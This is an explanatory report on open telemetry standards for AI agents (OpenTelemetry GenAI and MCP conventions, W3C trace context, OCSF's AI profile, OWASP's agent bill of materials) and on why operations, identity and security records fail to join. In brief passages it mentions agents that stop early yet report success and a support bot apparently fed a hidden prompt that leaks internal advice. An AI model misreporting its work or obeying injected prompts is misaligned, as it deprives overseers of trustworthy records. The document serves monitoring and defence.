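# Open telemetry standards for AI agents: shared records for identity, observability and security

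## What do operations, identity and security teams each record about an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. Operations, identity and security teams each keep records of this work. The operations team, which keeps software running, collects telemetry, the data that a running system emits about its own activity. The identity team manages accounts and permissions, and its systems log the credentials they issue. The security team gathers events from across the organisation in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where analysts search them for signs of misuse. Each record meets the needs of the team that keeps it, but using all three together is difficult, for instance when someone needs to trace a suspicious database query to the agent that ran it, the task it was working on and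 the person who requested the task.

A small task shows how the three teams' records differ. An employee asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales. The agent reads a spreadsheet from the company's file store and queries the customer database. It then starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to compare the figures with last year's, and the sub-agent runs its own query on the same database. Finally, the first agent posts the summary to a chat channel. Two open protocols often carry this kind of traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as the file store and the database, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

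### The operations team's trace

Operations teams want to know whether software works and, when it fails, where. Their standard instrument for following one request is the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a span as a single unit of work and a trace as the path that one request takes through the services that handle it. A trace of the sales task might look like this, with shortened identifiers and most of the model calls left out:

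| Span | Parent | Name | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | `invoke_agent sales-summariser` | 09:14:02 | 41 s |
| 02 | 01 | `chat` (a call to the language model) | 09:14:02 | 3 s |
| 03 | 01 | `execute_tool read_file` | 09:14:05 | 0.5 s |
| 04 | 01 | `execute_tool query_customers` | 09:14:10 | 1.5 s |
| 05 | 01 | `invoke_agent year-comparer` | 09:14:14 | 21 s |
| 06 | 05 | `execute_tool query_customers` | 09:14:17 | 1.6 s |
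| 07 | 01 | `execute_tool post_message` | 09:14:42 | 0.6 s |

All seven spans share one trace ID. Each has its own span ID and, except for the first, the ID of its parent, so software can rebuild the tree from the rows in any order. Span 01, the root, covers the whole task. Span 06 has span 05 as its parent, so an engineer can tell that the sub-agent ran the second query.

A span also carries attributes, which are named values that describe the work. The root span's attributes here include `gen_ai.agent.name`, set to `sales-summariser`, and `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which identifies the session with the employee. A developer can add others, such as a user ID, but nobody has in this trace. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* recommends using a span event to record something that happens at one moment within a step. A span event is in effect a short, timestamped log message.

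A log is a timestamped message, such as a line recording that the query returned 4,112 rows, and it need not belong to any particular request. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as the hourly error rate of the query tool. A metric can alert the team that queries have begun to fail, but the team needs the trace to find which step of which run failed, and often a log to find out why.

These records are hard to use across products unless the products use the same names. Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for attributes, so that a search written for one product's data also works on another's. The `gen_ai` names above come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still had the status "Development" in April 2026. Kovrr, a company that sells AI governance software, ran five coding agents on the same task for its *What OpenTelemetry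 Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026). One agent reported its token count (the amount of text the model processed) as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and another as plain `input_tokens`. A search for the standard name returns no data for the second agent and gives no error, so the gap is easy to miss.

OpenTelemetry was itself created to solve a similar problem. In *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far*, Sigelman and McLean (2019) announced that two overlapping open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, were merging to form it, because having two had confused developers and held both projects back. OpenTelemetry graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that hosts it, on 21 May 2026, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026).

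### How a trace crosses from one system to the next

To add its spans to the tree above, each component needs the ID of the trace it is working in, which it gets through context propagation. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains that when service A calls service B, A sends the trace ID and the ID of its current span. B then creates a new span with the same trace ID and records A's span as its parent. Instrumentation, the code that makes a system emit telemetry, usually does this without any work from the application's developer.

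By default the two identifiers travel in a web request header with a format set by W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium. The header, `traceparent`, looks like this:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The leading `00` is the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace ID, and the 16 after that are the caller's span ID. The final two characters hold flags. The 2021 version defines only one flag, which shows whether the caller may have recorded the trace. A companion header, `tracestate`, can hold up to 32 entries in tracing vendors' own formats. A service that receives `traceparent` can tie its work to a request, but neither header has a defined field for the agent, user or task behind that request.

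A third carrier, baggage, can hold arbitrary named values, so a developer could put the agent's name there. But every later service in the chain receives the baggage and may log it, so OpenTelemetry warns against using it for credentials or personal data.

Agents that call tools through MCP only recently gained a standard way to pass this context. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 fixes the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in request metadata, according to a 2026 guide to observing agents from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Several software development kits already did this informally. With the names fixed, a trace that begins in the agent's host application can follow a tool call into the MCP server and on to whatever that server calls.

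Spans do not normally go straight to the screen where an engineer reads them. The recommended route runs through a collector, a service that receives telemetry, processes it and passes it on. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes each pipeline in a collector as a chain: receivers take data in, processors can add or remove attributes or drop records altogether, and each exporter sends a full copy to its own destination. The application can hand off its data quickly and leave retries, encryption and the filtering of sensitive values to the collector, which is the reason that OpenTelemetry's *Collector* gives for using one. (The same documentation uses "agent" for a collector that runs beside an application on the same machine. That usage is older and has nothing to do with AI.)

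A collector could therefore send a copy of every agent trace to the security team's SIEM. This is sensible and would put two of the three records in one place, but it would not make them match.

### The identity system's token record

The sales agent does not log in as the employee. It runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a piece of software, here `svc-analytics`. When the agent's software needs access, it proves to the identity system that it holds the account's secret and receives an access token in return. The token is a credential that works for a limited time, and the software attaches it to each call. The identity system logs what it issued. Real products differ in their field names, but an entry of this type would hold roughly the following:

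- time issued: 08:51:30
- account: `svc-analytics`
- client application: `app-4471`
- permissions: read files, read customer data, post messages
- expires: 09:51:30
- token ID: `tk-88`

The software obtained this token while serving a different task, 23 minutes before the employee typed the request, and kept using it because it had not expired. One entry in the identity log therefore covers every access in the sales task and in any other task during that hour. Two other agents and a nightly reporting job use the same account. The employee, whose delegated authority the agent ultimately uses, does not appear at all.

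### The access events in the SIEM

The security team's record comes from the systems that the agent touched. Each of them writes its own audit log and sends a copy to the SIEM:

- 09:14:05, file store: `svc-analytics` read `Q3_sales.xlsx`
- 09:14:10, database: `reporting_ro` read the customer table
- 09:14:17, database: `reporting_ro` read the customer table
- 09:14:42, chat service: "Sales Bot" posted a message

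The agent's name changes at the database because a connector checks the token and then opens the database with its own login, `reporting_ro`. The chat service has a third name for the agent, which an administrator chose when installing the integration. No event marks the start of the sub-agent because it started inside the agent's own process, where none of these systems could record it, and its query looks exactly like the parent's.

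### Why the records do not join

Joining two sets of records means matching them on a value that both contain. The three records of the sales task have almost no values in common.

| | Trace (operations) | Token record (identity) | Access events (security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | `sales-summariser`, `year-comparer` | `svc-analytics`, `app-4471` | `svc-analytics`, `reporting_ro`, "Sales Bot" |
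| Employee | absent | absent | absent |
| Task | trace ID, conversation ID | absent | absent |
| Action | each tool call | permissions only | each access |
| Time | start and duration of each step | issue and expiry | moment of access |
| Record's own key | trace ID and span ID | token ID | event ID |

The agent has five names across the three records, or six counting its sub-agent's. Only `svc-analytics` appears in two of the records, and it identifies an account shared by four pieces of software. A table could map `sales-summariser` to `app-4471` and "Sales Bot", which would help as long as each agent had its own account and someone updated the table with every new deployment. Even then, the table would not distinguish between two runs of the same agent.

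Only the trace records the task, so nothing in the identity log or the SIEM distinguishes a query made for the sales summary from the same query made for another purpose, and purpose is often what an investigator most needs to establish. The keys can't link the records either, because each system generates its own and does not pass it to the others. The `traceparent` header could have carried the trace ID as far as the database connector. If the connector writes its logs through OpenTelemetry's software, that software can add the trace ID to each entry automatically. But the database's own audit log, which is the one that reaches the SIEM in this case, has no field for the trace ID. The chat service belongs to an outside supplier, and OpenTelemetry advises organisations to consider withholding trace context from external services because the identifiers can reveal some of the organisation's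 internal architecture.

The analyst can then match the records only by time, for example by pairing a span that began at 09:14:10 with a database event from the same second. This works when there is little activity. When several agents query one database through the same login, the analyst gets a list of possible actors rather than a single name. Kovrr reaches the same conclusion about shared service credentials.

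There may also be no trace, because many tracing systems keep only a sample. Dapper, the Google system whose 2010 paper gave the field the terms "trace" and "span", kept one trace in 1,024, as Kovrr points out. At that rate engineers still find a recurring slowdown, because it will turn up in a later sample, but a single improper query will almost certainly be missing from the stored traces.

In Kovrr's test of five products over six recorded sessions, the identifier for tying an agent's telemetry to a person or an account differed from vendor to vendor. The share of span attributes with standard `gen_ai` names ranged from 5% to 100%. The test is limited by its small size and by its publisher's business, which is joining such records. The exact range would surely change with other agents or later releases, but any organisation can easily check its own agents for this variation, which a shared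 format is meant to remove.

Joining the records is worthwhile because no single one contains everything. The trace shows that the agent called `query_customers` and which run the call belonged to. The database's log shows whether the database allowed the query and what it returned or changed. The identity log shows what the account had permission to do. An investigator who has only the access events cannot tell whether the agent followed its instructions or deviated from them, because both can produce identical queries.

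### What makes an agent harder to follow than an ordinary service

Some of these gaps also exist in conventional software, where shared accounts and mismatched names have long caused problems. Engineers work around them partly because they know what the software does. For example, a checkout service always calls the stock service and then the payment service, because a developer wrote it that way. An analyst who finds two of the expected events can infer the rest.

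An agent's model chooses the steps at run time. AAIF notes that the same request can lead to different sequences of tool calls on different occasions. There is therefore no fixed pattern to compare a run against. Tomorrow the sales agent might skip the spreadsheet and take everything from the database. The missing file event would not indicate a fault, unlike a missing payment event in the checkout service.

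When a query fails or returns something unhelpful, an agent may also try again, with the same wording or different wording. The SIEM then shows several reads of the customer table where the task called for one, a pattern that can also appear early in a data theft. Retries and other problems can occur even in runs that end with a correct result. AgentLens, a 2026 coding-agent study cited by AAIF, classed 10.7% of the successful runs in its sample as lucky passes because of blind retries, cycles of breaking and repairing the code, or missing checks. The figure covers one kind of agent and more than retries alone, so it is weak evidence of how often a sales agent would retry.

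Conventional alarms are of limited use here because an agent can fail without producing an error. It may call the wrong tool, read stale data or stop early and report success, and every span will still carry a normal status. AAIF describes a case at Port of Context, a group working on an open format for agent records. Its marketing and sales agent kept stopping partway through its runs, and from outside the cause looked like an unreliable tool or a temporary problem with the model. Then someone counted tokens and found that the agent was loading so much raw text that it hit a usage limit late in each run.

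Sub-agents are harder to record because they are created during the task. `year-comparer` was not in any inventory at 09:13 and had finished by 09:15. It had no account of its own, so neither the identity system nor the SIEM could have registered it. It appears in the trace as a branch because it ran inside the parent's process. If the parent had queued the work for later, the sub-agent would probably have started a new trace with a new ID. For this case, OpenTelemetry has span links, which connect a span in one trace to a span in another, and AAIF recommends giving each sub-agent its own linked trace. But the parent's software has to create the link, or pass on what the sub-agent's software needs to create it. If the parent calls a sub-agent at another company over A2A and follows the advice to withhold trace context from outsiders, the trace ends at that call.

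## What does OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI agents record, and how settled is it?

The span names in the sales task's trace come from OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions, its semantic conventions for model calls, agents and tools. They define a span for each type of operation, with a naming rule and a list of attributes, each of which has a requirement level. Instrumentation must always include `Required` attributes, and must include `Conditionally Required` ones when their condition holds, usually that the value is available. It should normally include `Recommended` attributes, and it includes `Opt-In` attributes only when someone switches them on. As of August 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", which allows incompatible changes between versions.

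### A span for each operation

Five spans cover model calls, agents and tools. The words in braces stand for values that the instrumentation fills in.

| Operation | Span name | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Call a model | `chat {model}` | `CLIENT`, or `INTERNAL` if the model runs in the same process |
| Create an agent | `create_agent {agent}` | `CLIENT` |
| Run an agent | `invoke_agent {agent}` | `CLIENT` for a remote agent, `INTERNAL` for one in the same process |
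| Run a workflow | `invoke_workflow {workflow}` | `INTERNAL` |
| Run a tool | `execute_tool {tool}` | `INTERNAL` |

A span's kind shows whether the software called a service outside its own process (`CLIENT`) or did the work within that process (`INTERNAL`).

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires two attributes on the span for a model call. `gen_ai.operation.name` records the type of call, such as `chat` for a conversational model, and `gen_ai.provider.name` records the supplier. Recommended attributes include the number of input and output tokens, the reason the model stopped, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. Separate attributes record the model requested and the model that generated the response, since a request for `gpt-4` may reach a dated release such as `gpt-4-0613`.

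The recorded provider name may be wrong because many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format. Instrumentation that recognises only the format may record `openai` for a model from another company. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the most likely provider based on the information available to the instrumentation, and suggests using the model names and server address as further clues.

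The `create_agent` span is mainly for hosted services, where a developer registers an agent once and calls it later. It records the agent's ID, name, description, version and model. The sales agent doesn't produce this span because it runs inside the company's own software. Even a hosted agent may have been created weeks before the run an investigator cares about, which would put the span in a different trace.

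Each run of an agent produces an `invoke_agent` span, which can hold the agent's ID and name, the conversation ID, a data source ID and the number of tokens used. The application supplies the agent's ID and name, so neither proves which agent acted. A later version of the conventions defines the span separately for remote agents, such as those on AWS Bedrock, and for agents that run in the same process as the application, such as those built with LangChain. Only the remote definition includes a server address. OpenTelemetry also dropped the response ID and the name of the responding model from the span, presumably because one run can involve multiple responses and models.

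`invoke_workflow` groups several agents that work together under one span. Whether instrumentation should emit this span depends on the framework. CrewAI has a "crew", a concept separate from the individual agents in it, so its instrumentation should emit a workflow span. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses special agents to direct other agents and already reports them as `invoke_agent`, so its instrumentation should not emit one. Two companies could therefore build the same arrangement of agents in different frameworks and get correct span trees with different shapes.

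The `execute_tool` span records the tool's name and, where available, its description, its type and the ID of the call. With every model call included, the sales task produces 12 spans:

```
invoke_agent sales-summariser           INTERNAL
├─ chat example-model                   CLIENT
├─ execute_tool read_file               INTERNAL
├─ chat example-model                   CLIENT
├─ execute_tool query_customers         INTERNAL
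├─ chat example-model                   CLIENT
├─ invoke_agent year-comparer           INTERNAL
│  ├─ chat example-model                CLIENT
│  ├─ execute_tool query_customers      INTERNAL
│  └─ chat example-model                CLIENT
├─ chat example-model                   CLIENT
└─ execute_tool post_message            INTERNAL
```

The tree has no workflow span because the sales agent itself decided to start the sub-agent.

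A span's position in the tree carries information that its attributes lack. In the April 2026 version, the attribute list for `execute_tool` includes neither an agent name nor a conversation ID. The two `query_customers` spans could therefore be identical apart from their times and IDs, and software has to trace each one to its parent to find out which agent ran it. If sampling or a failed export removes the parent, the agent's name is lost too. None of the five spans has a standard attribute for the employee who requested the work.

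Developers can copy the agent's name and conversation ID onto every span, and some products require this. Honeycomb, an observability company, needs both values for its Agent Timeline, which displays agents' activity. Instrumentation can therefore follow the conventions fully and still omit data that a product needs to group spans properly.

### Prompts, replies and tool arguments

By default the second `query_customers` span records that the sub-agent queried the customer database, and leaves out what it asked for. The query and the answer belong in two opt-in attributes:

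```
execute_tool query_customers

present without opting in:
  gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name             query_customers
  gen_ai.tool.type             datastore
  gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_19f2

opt-in:
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"quarter": "Q3", "year": 2025}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result      (the customer rows)
```

Prompts and replies are also opt-in. `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the conversation so far, and `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the reply. OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation not to capture any of them by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Storing them can be expensive, regulations may restrict it, and people allowed to read operational data are often not allowed to read customers' messages. Opting in to record the sales query's result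 would copy thousands of customer rows into the tracing system.

An organisation that wants the content can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for test environments and other settings where the volume is manageable and privacy is not an obstacle. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. A hook, which is code that the instrumentation calls at a set point, can upload the content. The hook should run whether or not sampling keeps the span, so an organisation could retain the full text of a conversation whose trace it has discarded. The April 2026 documentation did not yet define a common way to write the reference, so each organisation would have to choose its own.

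The switch varies between products. OpenTelemetry's Python package for GenAI instrumentation reads the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, a setting that an administrator gives a program when it starts. The package also includes an upload hook that works with several storage systems.

Leaving content off also makes it harder to trace cause and effect. When a model requests a tool call, its reply contains an ID for that call, and the tool's span repeats the ID in `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. But the model's reply is recorded in `gen_ai.output.messages`. Without that attribute, an investigator can't match the IDs and has to infer from timing which reply led to which tool call. This is easy in the sales task but harder when a model requests several calls to the same tool at once.

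### What the MCP conventions add

A tool span recorded by the agent does not cover what happens inside the tool's server. The conventions for MCP describe the traffic between the agent and that server. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists four attributes: the method, the protocol version, the session ID and the address of a resource. It defines 25 standard values for the method, including `initialize`, which opens a session, and `tools/call`, which runs a tool.

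MCP spans reuse `gen_ai.tool.name` for the tool's name. The observability vendor OpenObserve warns against using `mcp.tool.name`, which does not exist in the conventions. An example from Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, combines `mcp` and `gen_ai` attributes in a server span. The span for a tool called `echo` is named `tools/call echo`, with `mcp.method.name` set to `tools/call`, `gen_ai.tool.name` to `echo` and `gen_ai.operation.name` to `execute_tool`.

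This can lead to double counting. If the customer database sat behind a server like Elastic's, one query could produce two spans, `execute_tool query_customers` on the agent's side and `tools/call query_customers` on the server's. Both would have `execute_tool` as their operation, so counting spans with that value would give two tool calls where the agent made one. Filtering by `mcp.method.name` or by the service that emitted the span would separate them.

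The resource address, `mcp.resource.uri`, could be especially useful to a security team because it can identify the exact file or database schema that an agent read. It applies only when the agent uses MCP's resource methods, such as `resources/read`. The sales agent called a tool named `read_file` instead, so the name `Q3_sales.xlsx` would appear only in the tool's arguments, which are not recorded by default.

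Trace context travels to an MCP server in the request message, in a metadata field called `_meta`. Keys in that field normally begin with a domain name, but the Model Context Protocol project made an exception for the trace keys. Because the context is in the message, it can be sent without web headers. OpenObserve points out that this approach also works for the many MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages over standard input and output.

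Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, can add the context to outgoing calls through a public interface of the official `mcp` package for Python. In version 1.x of the package, reading the context on the server requires changing the package's private code. Version 2.x passes the context along automatically.

### Development status and the claim that the conventions are stable

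New releases have changed the GenAI conventions repeatedly. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for telemetry, lists the changes up to version 1.41:

| Version | Main changes to the GenAI conventions |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New structure for messages; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Event for evaluation results; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | MCP conventions |
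| 1.40 | Span for document retrieval; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | `invoke_workflow`; separate remote and in-process forms of `invoke_agent`; counts of reasoning tokens |

Version 1.37 made the largest breaking change by putting a conversation's messages together in a single attribute. Earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event. According to Greptime, long conversations then produced many small events that were hard to search and connect.

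OpenTelemetry removed the definitions from its main set of conventions in version 1.42.0. OpenTelemetry (2026) had created a separate repository for the GenAI and MCP conventions on 5 May 2026. By 22 May the repository had 123 open issues and no tagged version. The old documentation page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, linking to the new repository.

Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and says it was made so that the conventions could be developed and versioned independently. Wang, who writes for TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI models, reports that on 21 August 2026 the new repository still marked the conventions as Development and had no official release. The main set now marks the old definitions as deprecated. Wang stresses that this is only because they moved, so the label does not mean that OpenTelemetry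 has abandoned GenAI telemetry.

In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, published on 22 June, Shah (2026) instead says that OpenTelemetry had stabilised the conventions that month. The evidence is strongly against this. Wang read the repository two months later, and Shah also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although version 1.37 had already replaced that name. The move in the same month may have caused the confusion.

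The conventions were therefore still in Development on 21 August 2026, the date of the latest specific report from the repository. The new repository is the place to check for later changes, because OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old pages and many copies of them are still online. The new repository has no release, so a supplier that follows it can't cite a release number for anything added since the move. A promise to follow "the latest conventions" could mean different things in two contracts signed a month apart.

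The April 2026 pages mark `error.type`, `server.address` and `server.port`, which help engineers find failed calls, as Stable in the tables because they come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. Every attribute for the agent, model or tool is still in Development.

### The rule for older instrumentation

OpenTelemetry has a transition rule to protect organisations whose dashboards depend on the old names. It applies to instrumentation built on version 1.36.0 or earlier, from before the messages changed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* asks such instrumentation to keep emitting its existing version by default. An organisation that wants the newer names sets this environment variable:

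`OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN=gen_ai_latest_experimental`

The instrumentation should then emit the latest version that it supports and stop emitting the old one. The variable accepts a comma-separated list, so an organisation can add this value to others that control different parts of OpenTelemetry. (The April page on agent spans gives 1.34.0 instead of 1.36.0 in one line, probably a leftover from an earlier edition.)

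The rule prevents surprises but also keeps old names in use. A team that installs an up-to-date library and changes no settings may get the vocabulary of version 1.36.0. For the sales task, its model-call span would then record the provider in `gen_ai.system`, while a team with the setting switched on would record the same value in `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search across both teams' agents has to include both names.

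The documented setting, `gen_ai_latest_experimental`, replaces the old names with the new ones all at once, so teams have to update every saved search and alert that uses an old name at the same time. It selects the newest version that the installed library supports, so a later library upgrade can change the names again even if the setting stays the same. Teams can avoid this by keeping the library at a known version and testing each upgrade.

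### Other vocabularies for the same facts

Several companies invented their own names in 2023 and early 2024, before or around the time OpenTelemetry formed its group for generative AI. Two of their vocabularies remain common. OpenInference comes from Arize AI, which makes tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, and OpenLLMetry from Traceloop, an observability company. Both send their data through OpenTelemetry and differ from the official conventions in what they call things. The text of a model's reply shows the problem well:

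| Vocabulary | Where it puts the reply |
|---|---|
| GenAI conventions, 1.37 and later | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| GenAI conventions, 1.36.0 | an event named `gen_ai.choice` |
| OpenInference | `llm.output_messages.0.message.content` |
| OpenLLMetry, earlier releases | `gen_ai.completion.0.content` |

The structure differs as well as the name. OpenInference gives every message a numbered attribute, so the text of the first reply is a plain value that a search can match directly. The official attribute holds a list of messages, each with a role, one or more parts and the reason the model stopped, so a search has to look inside that structure to find the text. In programming languages that cannot yet put structured values on a span, the instrumentation writes the whole list as a single string.

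OpenLLMetry's name starts with `gen_ai`, so it is easy to mistake for an official one. Checking for that prefix is a poor test of whether a product follows the current conventions. Names also differ for simpler facts, such as which model was used. Anhaia, in *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026*, describes a dashboard that filters on `gen_ai.request.model` and silently misses the spans of a development kit that uses OpenInference's name, `llm.model_name`. Anhaia's post is one developer's account, but Kovrr found the same type of silent gap with token counts in its test.

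Other proposals try to cover things that the official conventions barely cover. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents from different makers, extends OpenTelemetry's data with a schema for multi-agent systems, where the group's behaviour matters as well as each agent's steps. AgentTrace, a research framework from 2026, divides an agent's records into operational, cognitive and contextual traces. Operational traces cover function calls and their timing. Cognitive traces contain prompts, replies and the reasoning the model writes out. Contextual traces cover exchanges with outside systems such as databases. Most of the content in AgentTrace's cognitive traces is opt-in under the GenAI conventions. An organisation that wants to study why an agent chose an action would have to switch on that content in either format.

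A draft on agent runtime telemetry also appeared in July 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which expires after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF has not endorsed it, so for now it is best read as a proposal with less standing than even an unfinished OpenTelemetry convention.

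### What "supports OpenTelemetry" means

A product can support OpenTelemetry without using any names from the GenAI conventions. OpenTelemetry's transport protocol, OTLP, delivers spans with any attributes, and a collector accepts them without checking the attribute names against the conventions. Wang distinguishes OTLP, which moves telemetry between systems, from the conventions, which help those systems interpret it the same way.

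Drupal, the open-source software for building websites, had this gap. Its AI observability module emitted valid OpenTelemetry spans with the attributes `provider`, `operation_type`, `model` and `token_usage`. The last packed all the token counts into one serialised list, so a search for `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` would find nothing and a database could not add up the counts without first unpacking them. In Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.*)*, a developer proposed emitting the official names alongside the old ones and removing the old ones in version 2.0. Emitting both takes some extra storage but gives users time to change their searches, which OpenTelemetry's own opt-in setting does not.

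Some products use two vocabularies permanently. TruLens, an open-source tool for evaluating AI applications, emits its own `ai.observability` attributes and adds `gen_ai` names where an official convention exists, according to TruLens' *Semantic Conventions*. An analyst who searches only for official names would miss whatever TruLens records that has no official equivalent. TruLens can also record the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenCode through hooks in those products.

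Support for the official names is also spreading to MCP software and model suppliers. A Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) produces spans and metrics that follow the MCP conventions and passes trace context in `_meta`. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of trace export from its Claude Platform, which can give customers a record of work done on Anthropic's side.

A product's claim to be "OpenTelemetry-compatible" is weak evidence that it uses the standard names, because the phrase can refer to the transport alone. All the products in Kovrr's test exported telemetry, but their use of the standard names varied widely. A buyer can check by running a short task with a known sequence of steps, such as the sales summary, and looking at the raw spans. The test should show whether the tool calls appear, which version's names they use and whether the spans from the sub-agent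 and the MCP server share the trace ID. The test is worth repeating after each upgrade while the conventions remain in Development.

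## How do security event formats describe the same activity?

Each event in a SIEM has to make sense on its own, whereas a span often depends on its parent for facts such as the agent's name. To make the sales agent's trace useful in a SIEM, someone has to rewrite its spans in a format designed for events. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a widely used open event format. AWS and Splunk announced it in August 2022, and it joined the Linux Foundation in November 2024, according to a guest post in VentureBeat. OCSF gives security products a common set of field names, so one search can cover events from several suppliers.

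### How OCSF is built

The smallest unit in OCSF is the attribute, such as a time or an IP address. Related attributes form an object. The `user` object, for instance, holds a name, an ID and a type. An event class defines which attributes and objects a particular kind of event contains, and each class belongs to a category. Numbers in the event show where it fits. For a read through an application programming interface (API), they are:

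```
category_uid   6        Application Activity
class_uid      6003     API Activity
activity_id    2        Read
type_uid       600302   API Activity: Read
```

The last number combines the class and the activity, so a search for 600302 finds API reads from any product.

In the sales task, the file store's event would fit the File Hosting Activity class, and the database's would fit Datastore Activity. The identity system's token record could probably become an Authentication event. All three classes appear in lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an independent republication of the schema. OCSF could therefore hold both the identity team's and the security team's records, but using the same format would not give those records any shared values.

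A profile is a named set of attributes, useful in many classes, that a producer can add to any class that allows it. Each event lists its profiles in `metadata.profiles`, so an analyst can find every event that uses a given profile, across all classes. An extension is a separate addition to the schema, usually for one supplier or platform. If a value doesn't fit in a class, profile or extension, the producer can put it in an object called `unmapped`, under any name.

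Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, distinguishes between people who extend the OCSF schema, people who translate source formats into it, and analysts who search the resulting data. The translators' choices matter a great deal for agents because much of what an agent does has no obvious place in OCSF.

### The profile for AI operations

OCSF's maintainers released version 1.8.0 on 16 March 2026. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, it added a profile called `ai_operation` to describe AI workloads. lmodel's *Class* page for the profile shows only two fields:

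| Field | What it holds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `ai_model` | The model's provider, name, version and ID | Recommended |
| `message_context` | Context for an exchange with an AI system, including protocol, role, client and session | Optional |

An event that includes `ai_model` must give the model's provider and name, according to lmodel's entry for that object. The profile also covers token counts. VentureBeat's guest post describes a customer support bot that begins to reveal internal troubleshooting advice. A sudden rise in prompt tokens could be a sign that someone had fed the bot a large hidden prompt or that it had retrieved too much background material.

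The profile applies to API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity (programs starting and stopping), but not to File Hosting Activity. The file store therefore could not add the profile to its own record of the spreadsheet read. The agent's software could add the profile if it recorded the same read as an API call.

The profile's description mentions agent activities, but neither field identifies an agent. The sales agent and its sub-agent use the same model, so their `ai_model` values would be identical. OCSF has an object called `agent`, but it means a sensor, which is monitoring software that a security team installs on a computer. Putting `year-comparer` there would record it as a security tool.

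lmodel generated its pages from a development version of 1.9.0, so these two fields were still the whole profile at that point. Version 1.9.0 had probably come out by 26 August 2026, when United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed bringing a draft international standard into line with it. OCSF's own schema site is the place to check whether the final release changed the profile.

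### The missed date for an international standard

That draft belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. AWS wrote in March 2026 that ITU member states had supported OCSF in December 2025 and that ratification was due by June 2026. The ITU's records show that ratification did not happen by then.

Before the ITU's security study group can approve the draft, it must "determine" it, meaning judge the text ready for approval. Neither ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2025), on the December meeting, nor ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2026), on the June meeting, lists OCSF among the texts determined or approved. The December support that AWS reported was therefore not a formal step towards approval. ITU-T's *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019), the draft's entry in the ITU's work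 programme, still gave its status as "under study" on 10 June 2026, with low priority and a target date of September 2027.

The Russian Federation criticised the draft in a paper submitted in August 2026, *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026). The study group's next full meeting is in January 2027. Organisations can already use OCSF, which is an open format with regular releases, but as of October 2026 a supplier would be wrong to call it an ITU standard.

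### OWASP's Agent Observability Standard

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has tried to fill some of the gaps for agents. Two parts of its Agent Observability Standard (AOS) concern records: an inventory of an agent's components, and rules for using OpenTelemetry and OCSF to describe what the agent does.

The inventory is the Agent Bill of Materials, or AgBOM. Software companies already use bills of materials to list the packages in a product, so that a customer can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* adds the components that are specific to agents:

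- models, with their version, endpoint and context window
- tools, with their description and endpoint
- knowledge sources and memory
- capabilities, including the MCP servers and other agents that the agent has discovered

The sales agent's AgBOM would list the model, the file, database and chat tools, and `year-comparer`. It has to change whenever a component appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. `year-comparer` existed for 21 seconds, so a single sales summary could trigger two updates. An investigator would need the AgBOM version that was current at 09:14:17, but OWASP's example events don't refer to an AgBOM. They include the agent's own version number, which would not change when a tool did.

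For the inventory, OWASP extends three existing bill-of-materials formats: CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID. Only the CycloneDX version has reached a working draft, and OWASP is asking for help with the other two.

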